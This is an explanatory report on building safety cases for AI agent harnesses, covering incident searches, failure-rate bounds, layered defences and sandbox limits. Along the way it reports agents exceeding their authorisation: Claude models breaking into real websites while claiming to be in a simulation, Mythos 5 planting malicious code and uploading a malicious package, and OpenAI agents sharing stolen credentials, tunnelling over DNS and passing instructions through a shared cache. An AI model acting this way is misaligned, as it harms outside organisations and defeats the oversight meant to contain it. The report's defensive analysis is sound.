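In that search, Anthropic missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that had agreed to investigate the incidents. The set contained the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

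Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to security, and the logs of agents working for other agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

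This is good evidence that Anthropic's own records do not contain many more incidents like the four, though its strength depends on two things that could go wrong in any search.

The first is coverage. The fourth incident was missed because nobody had searched the transcripts that recorded it, and reading the others more carefully would not have found it. The second search largely fixes this for transcripts that Anthropic holds. But other organisations also run Claude, so a search of Anthropic's own transcripts can miss severe incidents. The second search did not cover AISI's exercise, for example, in which Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in a public project.

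Second, a search may include the right transcript but fail to recognise the incident in it. The wider search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that recognised only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The result therefore can't rule out that the search misses half of all incidents. The known incidents may also be easier than average to recognise, because earlier searches had found them.

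An operator can directly measure how well the search recognizes incidents by planting realistic invented ones among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. Finding all of 59 planted incidents would support a detection rate of at least 95% for incidents of that kind. The planted incidents should go in before the first stage, because Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts that the first stage set aside.

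An incident record also depends on what counts as an incident. The September result covered only cases as severe as the four, so it didn't rule out milder ones, and Anthropic reported some of those a month later. A vendor that says it has had "no serious incidents" should define "serious" and say how many less serious incidents it has had.

An incident record is also better evidence of what happened than of why it happened. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, after a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Anthropic had also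 been somewhat reassured that the newest model involved stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

### What no incidents in n runs can show

If each run of an agent has the same small probability p of causing an incident, independently of the other runs, the chance that n runs all finish without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ.

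A high value of p would make a long clean record very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If Anthropic had found no incidents in its 141,006 runs, the bound would have been 3/141,006, or about 2 in 100,000. That is the highest rate that would still be reasonably plausible after that many clean runs. The actual rate could be far lower, or even zero.

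The bound assumes that the search would have detected every incident. If it detects only a share d of them, the chance that a run produces a *detected* incident is d × p. The clean record limits that product to 3/n, so

p ≤ 3/(d × n).

The bound doubles to about 4 in 100,000 if the search detects half of all incidents (d = 0.5), and rises to about 2 in 10,000 if it detects one in ten. If an operator reviews only a sample of transcripts, as Anthropic generally did before July, n has to be the number of runs reviewed, not the total number of runs.

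### Runs that share a cause

The first search found incidents in six runs. Dividing 6 by 141,006 gives about 4 in 100,000, but this is a poor estimate of the risk per run because four of the six runs were repeats of one evaluation. In that evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website. When it could not reach the fictional target, it found the real website through an open connection, and it made this same mistake in all four runs.

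Counting incidents instead of runs gives 3 in 141,006, or about 2 in 100,000. This removes repeats from the numerator but not from the denominator, and most of the 141,006 runs were probably repeats of some exercise. The same company built the exercises in which all four incidents occurred, so the incidents were not entirely independent.

It is better to count the things that could independently have gone wrong. For the open connection, that count is closer to the number of separately configured environments than to the number of runs. If 141,006 clean runs had come from, say, 1,000 environments, the upper bound on the chance that the next new environment has a dangerous misconfiguration would be 3 in 1,000. That is about 140 times the bound per run, and running the same environments again would do little to lower it.

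Agents can also make runs depend on one another. In AISI's exercise, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials in the same way. If a harness lets agents leave material where others can find it, one failure may lead to a cluster of failures, which a formula that assumes independent runs will badly underestimate.

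### Choosing the denominator

The larger search found one more affected run, for a total of seven, but made the denominator about 3,400 times larger. The incident rate therefore depends heavily on which transcripts are counted.

| What is counted | Runs | Affected runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's second search | 481 million | 7 | About 15 in a billion |
| Transcripts flagged for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | About 8 in 10 million |
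| Security evaluations in the first search | 141,006 | 6 | About 4 in 100,000 |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise, with internet access on | 43 | 9 | About 21 in 100 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the figure in the top row, but most of the 481 million transcripts presumably gave the agent no opportunity to fail this way. An agent summarising a document in a sealed sandbox will not break into a company, so a million such runs are no evidence of what it would do with an open connection and instructions to attack something.

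The 141,006 runs come closer to a useful denominator for the risk from a misconfigured exercise, since they were all security evaluations in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but they are still a broad category. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the connection was actually open and the model had trouble reaching its intended target.

The closest available figure is AISI's nine runs in 43, which Anthropic also reports. That rate is about 5,000 times the one from Anthropic's first search, but the two measure different things. AISI counted any unsanctioned action with an impact on real people or organisations, including failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But much of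 the difference is probably due to exposure, because all 43 runs combined an open connection with a difficult task that involved attacking something.

AISI's overall figure of 10 affected runs in 122 has a similar problem, because it averages over very different models. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected, and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models had no affected runs, but only 44 runs in total. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on their combined rate is about 7%, which is much too high to conclude that they are safe in this setting.

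The right denominator for an incident rate depends on the claim. A company can estimate next year's incidents from the rate over all its use, provided next year's use will be similar. If it wants to know how likely an incident is when someone leaves a connection open, it needs the rate among runs where one was open. A vendor should give both rates, along with the number of runs with an open connection and how it counted them.

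### Very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 examined the limits of this kind of evidence for software in systems such as aircraft controls, where a common target was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take about 34 years.

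Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the problem in terms of what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about a system, and then sees it run for a time s without failing, should give it a chance of

s/(s + t)

of running for a further time t without failing. If t equals s, the chance is one half. So after one clean year, and with no other evidence, a failure in the next year is about as likely as not. For a high chance of a clean year ahead, the observer needs many clean years behind. Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether good engineering practice, or a model of how a system's parts fail, could make up the difference. They thought that combining such evidence would help, but not enough to demonstrate rates as low as these.

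Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion and applied it to systems that rely on redundant programs. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Ordinary testing can establish the first rate. But the second depends on the failures being independent, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish that at such low rates.

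Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, an agent's developer can accumulate runs very quickly. Supporting a rate below one incident in 100 million runs would require 300 million runs without an incident, and Anthropic has searched 481 million transcripts. The other conditions are harder to meet. All 300 million runs would have to be exposed to the failure and independent of one another, the search would have to catch every incident, and the model and harness would have to stay the same throughout. Anthropic's transcripts do not come close to meeting those conditions, and Anthropic did not collect them for this purpose.

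Most claims about a harness don't require a failure rate near one in a billion. If a mistake does little damage and is easy to undo, a bound of 1 in 1,000 may be adequate, and 3,000 suitable runs can support it. Claims are harder to support when the harm would be intolerable even once.

### Severe harm, new models and unreported events

At 10,000 tasks a day, even a rate of 2 in 100,000 means an incident every five days on average. That may be acceptable if the incident is a misplaced file, but not if it is the deletion of a hospital's records. A record with many minor incidents and no severe ones doesn't show that severe ones are impossible, because chance sometimes determines how severe an incident is. AISI judged that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Near misses like these are worth recording because they are much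 more common than disasters and show which layers stopped the harm.

OpenAI's record before July 11 already contained several serious warnings, in the form of unauthorised internet access and attacks on internal services, but it would have been empty or nearly so if only break-ins at other companies counted. A buyer who asks only for "incidents" might never hear of these warnings.

A clean record built up with earlier models is also weaker evidence about a new one, and the newest model, which the customer is about to use, usually has the shortest record. If 141,006 clean runs were divided equally among ten models, each would have about 14,100 runs, and the bound for each would be about 2 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 100,000. Pooling the runs is reasonable only if the models behave alike, and AISI's results suggest that they may not.

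Changes to the harness have a similar effect. After the incidents, Anthropic added a classifier that ends a run when a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. OpenAI removed the compromised package service from its research environment. The old incident rates therefore no longer describe either company's set-up. In October, Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. If no Claude model misuses a website in those evaluations afterwards, that is probably because none of them could reach one.

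Unreported incidents are the hardest to account for. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by its first incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public registry, which removed it within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own transcripts. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems but at first had no way of knowing that it should contact OpenAI. A vendor that relies on victims to report harm will therefore undercount its incidents.

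Customers may keep quiet about incidents because of embarrassment or legal risk, and many keep no logs that would show what an agent did. When customers run a harness on their own machines, the vendor may not know what incidents occurred or how much the harness was used. Its statement that it "knows of no incidents" may then be true but give a buyer almost no evidence about safety. The statement would be much stronger evidence if the vendor could also say how many customers send it logs, who reads them, and what share of planted incidents the readers find.

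### Testing a human safeguard with operating data

Records of ordinary use can also test a safety case's assumptions, even when there has been no incident. Claude Code originally asked permission before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network, and the protection depended on users refusing the bad requests. The 93% approval rate given earlier comes from Anthropic's usage data. The company also found that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

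The 93% approval rate does not by itself prove that users were careless, because the rate could be the same whether they refused all the harmful requests or almost none. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user might refuse those 10 and another 60 that were harmless but unwanted, which gives an approval rate of 93%. A user who refused 70 requests at random would have the same rate but would approve about nine of the 10 harmful ones.

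The decline in attention is more telling, because nothing about the requests would explain it. It suggests that approval protects users least when an agent is doing a lot of work and there are the most chances for something to go wrong. Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox that lets routine commands run without asking, which reduced the number of requests by 84%.

More data could show whether this restored the safeguard. Since the sandbox handles the routine requests, the remaining ones should be riskier on average, and attentive users should refuse a larger share of them. An approval rate that stayed near 93% would suggest that users were still approving requests without paying attention.

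The data also showed that experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. A safety case that relies on someone approving each step may therefore describe new users better than experienced ones. Interrupting can work well when an agent is slowly going off course, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent an e-mail.

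Other human checks had mixed results in 2026. In AISI's case, a maintainer refused the malicious code despite pressure from fictitious people. In two other cases, detection worked but people did not act on the warnings. OpenAI's on-call staff had the right alert but let the evaluation continue. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some training environments as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use too long.

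A buyer most needs to know how often people refuse the requests they ought to refuse. Companies already measure something similar when they send their own staff fake phishing e-mails. An agent's operator could occasionally insert a request that looks harmful but does nothing, such as one to send a file of fake credentials to an outside address, and record how many users approve it. If 30 of 100 users do, the operator can't assume in a safety case that the approval step stops more than about 70% of such requests.

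## Combining the evidence and deciding what remains at risk

A buyer may have a proof about one part of a harness, fuzzing results for another, a red-team report on last month's version and an incident record from other customers. A safety case is a way to work out what this evidence shows as a whole. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

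### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe one current method, Assurance 2.0, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. The developer starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. Each step also has a side-claim stating the conditions under which the step is sound. For example, if a developer argues that a harness is safe because it handles three hazards, the side-claim is that there are no others.

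Evidence enters the case in two stages. The first is a measured claim about what someone observed, such as "the fuzzer ran 100 million inputs and reported no failures". The second is a useful claim about what the observation means, such as "the path check never accepts a file outside the workspace". Using the first claim to justify the second requires an argument about the inputs and the test oracle. If a vendor gives only the measured claim, the buyer has to supply that argument.

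Feakins and colleagues found a similar omission in a published AI safety case, which gave no argument connecting its evidence to the claim that the system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks. They also object that AI developers tend to write the case after building the system, and then argue that the system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test too, but their case rests mainly on decisions they made throughout the design. Similarly, a decision to leave the general-purpose shell out of a harness is better evidence than a red team's failure to misuse a shell that was included.

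Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases help at all. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that developers collect evidence throughout development for a good safety case, and that the objection applies to what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. Both sides have a point, and a buyer can often tell which kind of document a vendor has written by looking for doubts that led to a change in the product.

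### Recording and answering doubts

In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a reason why a claim might be false. The developer records it beside the claim and must either answer it or openly accept it as a residual doubt.

Answering one doubt can raise another, as happened with Claude Cowork. The first defeater was that hidden instructions could cause files to be sent to an attacker's Anthropic account, and Anthropic answered it with the second proxy, inside the virtual machine. But an agent might gain full control of the virtual machine. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork, and two of them operate outside the machine's kernel and would still work if that happened. The doubt would stay open until a safety case established whether an agent with full control could get around the new proxy.

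Bloomfield and Rushby judge whether a doubt is acceptable by how likely it is to be justified and how bad the worst consequence would be. A significant doubt needs a fix. A minor one is tolerable alone, but several may not be, so someone has to count them. In their example, a program analyser leaves some warnings for people to judge, and 10 might be acceptable but 100 might not. Negligible doubts stay unimportant even in large numbers.

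### How confidence combines

Bloomfield and Rushby also give rules for combining confidence, which they treat as an assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true. The right rule depends on how the sub-claims are related. The table applies five of their rules to the same three sub-claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| Relationship between the sub-claims | Rule | Confidence in the main claim |
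|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and they may depend on one another | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important hazard | Take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the same claim, but they may overlap completely | Take the highest | At least 90% |
| Each supports the same claim, and they are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

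The results range from 55% to 99.7%, so a vendor who combines several favorable figures without explaining how they relate has shown very little. Bloomfield and Rushby rework an example from AI safety, a plan to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case, and then take the system offline. Assessors had 48%, 81% and 56% confidence in these steps. Each step depends on the one before it, so the confidences multiply, and confidence in the whole plan is only about 22%.

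Independence makes the biggest difference when two kinds of evidence support the same claim. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence and program analysis gives 90%. If they are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. If the assessor is only 90% confident that they are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation gives 89.5% confidence, which is lower than testing gives by itself. This figure is too low, because the calculation assumes that no confidence remains if independence fails. An assessor who can't justify independence can use the stronger result, 95%, but then the program analysis adds no confidence.

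Some safety researchers distrust such numbers because they look more precise than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger and cite the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check the logic of a case first and then use numbers, mainly to find the case's weak points.

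### Two layers, one of them possibly perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyze how often two protective layers will fail together when one of them might have no design faults. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when it needs to act). The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have no design faults.

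Two ordinary programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will generally fail together more often than once in a million, which is the rate you get by multiplying their failure rates. This is because some demands are harder than others, so a demand that the first program fails on is more likely than average to make the second fail too.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the second channel is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. Let p_A be the chance that channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. Then

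P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

We can multiply the two probabilities because B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, so knowing about it doesn't change the chance that A fails on this particular demand. If the chance that A fails on the demand (p_A) is 1 in 1,000 and the chance that B is imperfect (p_B) is 1 in 100, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 100,000.

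The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average over two very different possibilities. Suppose a service faces 10,000 demands a day and channel A fails on about ten of them. There is a 99% chance that channel B is perfect and catches every failure, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect and, in the worst case, misses all ten every day. A buyer who reads the figure as a small risk on each demand would miss the 1% chance of having bought a product that could fail repeatedly every day.

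Assessors also never know p_A and p_B exactly, and the same misunderstanding may affect both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes common to the two channels, which gives a bound of approximately

C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the bound in the example to 2 in 100,000. Making each channel ten times better would lower the bound only to about 1 in 100,000, because C would then make up nearly all of it. UK guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends using a value of at least 1 in 100,000 for common causes, regardless of what engineers claim about the individual channels.

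Littlewood and Rushby also report a rule that works with confidence levels: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is too, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands.

### Why a harness may not qualify

This result seems to apply to an agent. Channel A would be the model and its classifiers, which usually block harmful actions, and channel B would be a small, verified check on outgoing requests. Anthropic's 0.1% attack success rate for single attempts on Opus 4.7 matches the 1 in 1,000 in the example.

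But p_A is the failure rate on demands that arise at random in real use, and an attacker chooses the demand. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. With that prompt, p_A is close to 1, so the bound is close to p_B, or 1 in 100. Against an attacker who has found a reliable prompt, almost all the protection therefore comes from the boundary check.

The two channels must also guard against the same harm, so that either could prevent it alone. Many layers of a harness don't do this. For example, Claude Code's sandbox and its permission rules cover different tools, so if one fails, the other may not be able to prevent the harm, and multiplying their failure rates would be meaningless.

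Channel B must be simple enough for perfection to be plausible. A short program that compares an account name with a list might qualify, but a virtual machine with a complete operating system would not. Perfection also requires more than a proof of correctness because, as Littlewood and Rushby point out, a program proved correct against a flawed specification can still fail. Cowork's original proxy, for example, followed its policy exactly but was still imperfect in their sense. In later work on such pairs of channels, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

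The channels should share as little as possible, but the layers of a harness often share a settings file, an operating system and an administrator.

A second channel can also stop actions that were safe. Littlewood and Rushby count these false alarms separately, because a design that misses fewer dangers may raise more false alarms. In a harness, false alarms block useful work and give users a reason to turn the layer off.

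### When more evidence adds little

More evidence about the same layer can also raise confidence less than expected. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a case with two lines of evidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands: thousands of passed tests and a verification of the system against its specification. The tests are useful only if the oracle that judges their results is right, and the verification is useful only if the specification is right.

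In one example, either line of evidence alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%. The doubts were linked because people who misunderstand what a system should do are likely to get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

In another example, adding 19,921 successful tests to a successful verification raised confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%. In a third example, adding a successful verification to successful tests *lowered* confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%.

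The third result is surprising, but it can be explained by Littlewood and Wright's assumption that verification against a wrong specification always succeeds. A success could therefore mean that the system was good or that the specification was wrong. In this example, a success raised the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%, and a system built to a wrong specification is more likely to fail. Moon and Varshney's document workflow is a real example of an easy success, since Dafny accepted a proof in which one condition had nothing to constrain.

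The drop requires some extreme numbers, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether it would happen with real experts and real systems. A gain smaller than expected seems much more likely in practice. If a vendor proves that a harness follows its policy and then fuzzes it with an oracle based on the same policy, a mistake in the policy will affect both the proof and the fuzzing. A red team that tries to get a file to its own account can still reveal the mistake, because its measure of success doesn't depend on the policy.

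### A worked claim

One example is the claim that a coding agent cannot send workspace files to a recipient the customer has not approved. In this example, the claim must hold even if the model follows hostile instructions.

The claim has to cover all outgoing data, because an agent can encode a file or include parts of it in an ordinary-looking message. It also has to cover requests for web pages. A request sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and the agent can put data in the address. The claim therefore can't hold for an agent that is free to visit any website, however good its sandbox is.

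For an agent with narrower access, the case might have five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| The policy identifies recipients by account, not only by domain | Review of every function of each approved service; red-team attempts to reach a stranger's account | Functions that nobody noticed or that the service adds later |
| The check refuses every recipient not on the list | A proof of the decision rule, with differential testing of the production code, as for Cedar | Mistakes in working out whose account a request will reach |
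| All outgoing data passes through the check | Review of the design; attempts by a strong model to get out by any route | Unknown flaws in the sandbox, and tools that run outside it |
| Customers run the configuration that the vendor tested | A test at each start that stops the agent if a control is missing; records of settings and blocked requests | Changes after the agent starts |
| Approved recipients keep the files to themselves | Checks on who can read each approved repository or folder | Later changes by people outside the vendor's control |

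The side-claim is that these five cover every way for a file to reach an unapproved recipient. One defeater is the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses. A lookup is an outgoing message, so a harness that checks only web traffic may miss it. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes an example from September, when OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS to reach a remote chatbot. The vendor could answer this defeater by also controlling lookups and testing that the control works.

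All five sub-claims must be true and may depend on one another, so a cautious assessor adds up the doubts about each. Suppose the assessor has 95% confidence in four of them but only 70% in the third, that all outgoing data passes through the check. The doubts total 50%, so the assessor can be at least 50% confident in the whole claim. Proving the second sub-claim beyond doubt would raise this minimum by 5 points, while doing the same for the third would raise it by 30. A vendor who wants to strengthen this case should therefore work on the sandbox before improving the proof of the second sub-claim.

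The customer can also greatly reduce the damage a failure would do, for example by keeping passwords and customer records out of the workspace. This does not make the claim more likely to be true.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

The worked claim needs several kinds of evidence because each has a different weakness.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Main assumption | Residual risk |
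|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The modelled harness follows its written policy for every action it can receive | Every outside effect passes through the part that the proof covers | The policy permits a harm, or an effect takes another route |
| Fuzzing and differential testing | Failures are rare among the generated inputs, or two implementations agree on them | The oracle recognises the failure, and the inputs resemble those in real use | An attacker picks an unusual input, or both implementations share a mistake |
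| Red-teaming | These attackers did or did not break this version in the time they had | Real attackers have no more skill, access or time | A stronger attacker or model finds a way through |
| Incident records | An upper limit on the failure rate in past use, such as 3/n | Someone would have noticed a failure, and future use will be similar | Incidents went undetected, or a severe one has not happened yet |

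The method in one row can sometimes test the assumption in another. A red team can look for effects that bypass a verified check, and an incident can reveal a harm that the policy permits. But adding a row to the safety case does little to reduce the risk from an assumption that nobody tests.

### Common causes

A single mistake can defeat several layers at once. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two of its four engines over Europe in 2005, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one appeared healthier. That one had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both computers had failed. The error in assessing the computers' health therefore disabled both the backup computer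 and the independent alarm.

In Anthropic's security exercises, a misconfiguration left the internet connection open, which removed the network barrier and also made the prompt's description of the environment false. Mythos 5 and a monitor that later read its reasoning both treated the real internet as a simulation. A safety case that counted the barrier, the model's judgement and the monitor as three independent layers would therefore have greatly overstated the protection.

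Sometimes one component controls whether another applies. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. Even if the sandbox is sound, it has no effect on those commands.

One layer of protection can also make another less useful. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors their computers for signs of an attack. The virtual machine that isolates Cowork's code from the rest of the computer also prevents this software from monitoring activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that adopts Cowork may gain containment but lose some ability to notice an attack.

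The tools that produce the evidence can fail too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for a fictional robotics company that uses an AI coding agent. It finds that attacks on the assurance tools could lead to harm. If an agent can edit its own tests or logs, one action can cause a failure and remove the evidence of it. A reviewer should therefore ask which single setting, account or person could disable more than one layer.

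### When evidence expires

Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Because a harness changes often, each piece of evidence should come with a list of the changes that would invalidate it.

Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside a virtual machine, including the loop that sends prompts to the model and acts on its replies. Anthropic saw a security advantage in this, because no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product became unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem.

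Anthropic says that moving the agent loop from the virtual machine to the user's computer had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the agent's code can access. That is plausible for the code. But the original argument relied on there being no process outside the machine, so it no longer applies as stated. Tests of an agent sealed inside the machine also don't cover a loop that runs outside it. The vendor has to show what that loop can do when it receives a hostile reply from the model.

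Anthropic also moved local tool servers outside the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's computer that give the agent extra tools, such as database access. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and some needed to interact with other programs on the computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. Each server is a new route by which a file could leave, so evidence about the virtual machine's network controls is not enough to support the worked claim.

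A tool can change even when the harness doesn't. A customer can inspect a local tool and pin its version, but the owner of a remote tool can change it at any time after the customer has approved it. Anthropic recommends trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first, which is sensible but doesn't protect against a tool that changes after the trial.

A prompt injection that gets into memory files the agent reloads at each start can affect every later session. Tests on agents with empty memories may therefore understate the risk for an agent that has been running for months.

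A new model needs new escape tests, even if a proof about the harness still holds. Broader permissions also increase the possible damage when the chance of a failure stays the same. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

Evidence can also become outdated when someone discovers a flaw. Green recounts that when OpenAI rebuilt a compromised server in July, it did not patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Any earlier evidence that the kernel would contain an agent was out of date from the day the flaw became known.

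### Does sandboxing suffice?

Experts disagree about how far a sandbox can be relied on to prevent harm. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that the standard isolation tools in its products had been dependable, but its own proxy had failed. It concluded that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds itself. This is a reason to prefer established sandboxes to new ones.

In August, the security firm Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Schneier (2026) quotes this finding in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* and says of using a virtual machine, "It won't work". The model Trail of Bits tested, GPT-5.6-Cyber, succeeded often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The firm blames the amount of software exposed to attack, since even a virtual display gives an agent more code to exploit.

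Both accounts can be right. Anthropic described its experience with its own products, where most users don't ask the agent to break out, while Trail of Bits tested what a model with strong hacking skills can do. A buyer who expects attackers to direct the agent should give more weight to the Trail of Bits result. That result is also a reason to remove unneeded features from a virtual machine, since removing them strengthens the sandbox without relying on the model.

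Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that agents can influence one another through shared channels, which stronger sandboxes would not prevent. He says he is mainly refereeing other people's arguments, but one of his examples is hard to dismiss. In OpenAI's incident, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green argues that the same could happen with personal agents that share e-mail, Slack or documents. One agent could receive a hostile message and pass it to the next, as a computer worm spreads. This could happen even if every sandbox worked perfectly, because reading and writing messages is part of each agent's job.

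This is a strong argument against judging each agent's sandbox separately, though it doesn't show whether such a worm would spread far in practice. Green notes that OpenAI has published evidence of models passing on self-replicating prompt injections, but that nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, also distinguishes sandboxes, which determine whether an agent can reach a resource, from limits on the agent's authority, which determine what it may do there. In CoSAI's example, a gym restricted which service its agent could call but not whose reservations the agent could act on. A better sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the agent was supposed to call that service.

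In its September assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic says they would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is good evidence for isolation. But Anthropic also calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers" and counts the model's own behaviour among them, saying that Claude should behave well when the others fail. The evidence for isolation doesn't undermine this view, since the isolation did fail and the models then had the chance to behave better than they did.

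People disagree partly because they are considering different harms. If an agent has no network connection and handles nothing that other agents will read, a safety case can rely mostly on a well-tested sandbox. Few useful agents are that isolated. Once an agent is allowed to send messages or change shared documents, somebody has to restrict how it uses those channels, but some harmful uses will look exactly like legitimate ones. Good model behaviour can reduce that risk, but nobody can call it "possibly perfect" in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. A safety case should therefore treat it as a way to reduce the number of failures, not as a reason to accept a known hole in the sandbox.

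### Who accepts the remaining risk

Someone has to decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Barrett and colleagues worry that this person may approve a case without understanding it, especially now that AI can quickly produce convincing documents. They propose a written statement in which the decision-maker shows that they can explain the case, predict what would happen if something changed, and challenge its assumptions. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues designed tests for these abilities but have not tried them on anyone, so it is unclear how well the tests would work.

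They also found that a company using an AI model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which it could include in its own safety case. The leading developers do not currently supply one, so a customer writing the case for the worked claim would have to rely on system cards and its own tests for all its evidence about the model.

Outside auditors might fill some of that gap, but an audit's value will depend on what the auditors can see and whether customers can read the results. For comparison, Anthropic's agreement with METR about the 2026 incidents gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. An auditor with similar access could check whether a harness's settings match those in the tests and whether the search for incidents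 covered the right records. An auditor who sees only the finished safety case could check its reasoning but not the evidence behind it.
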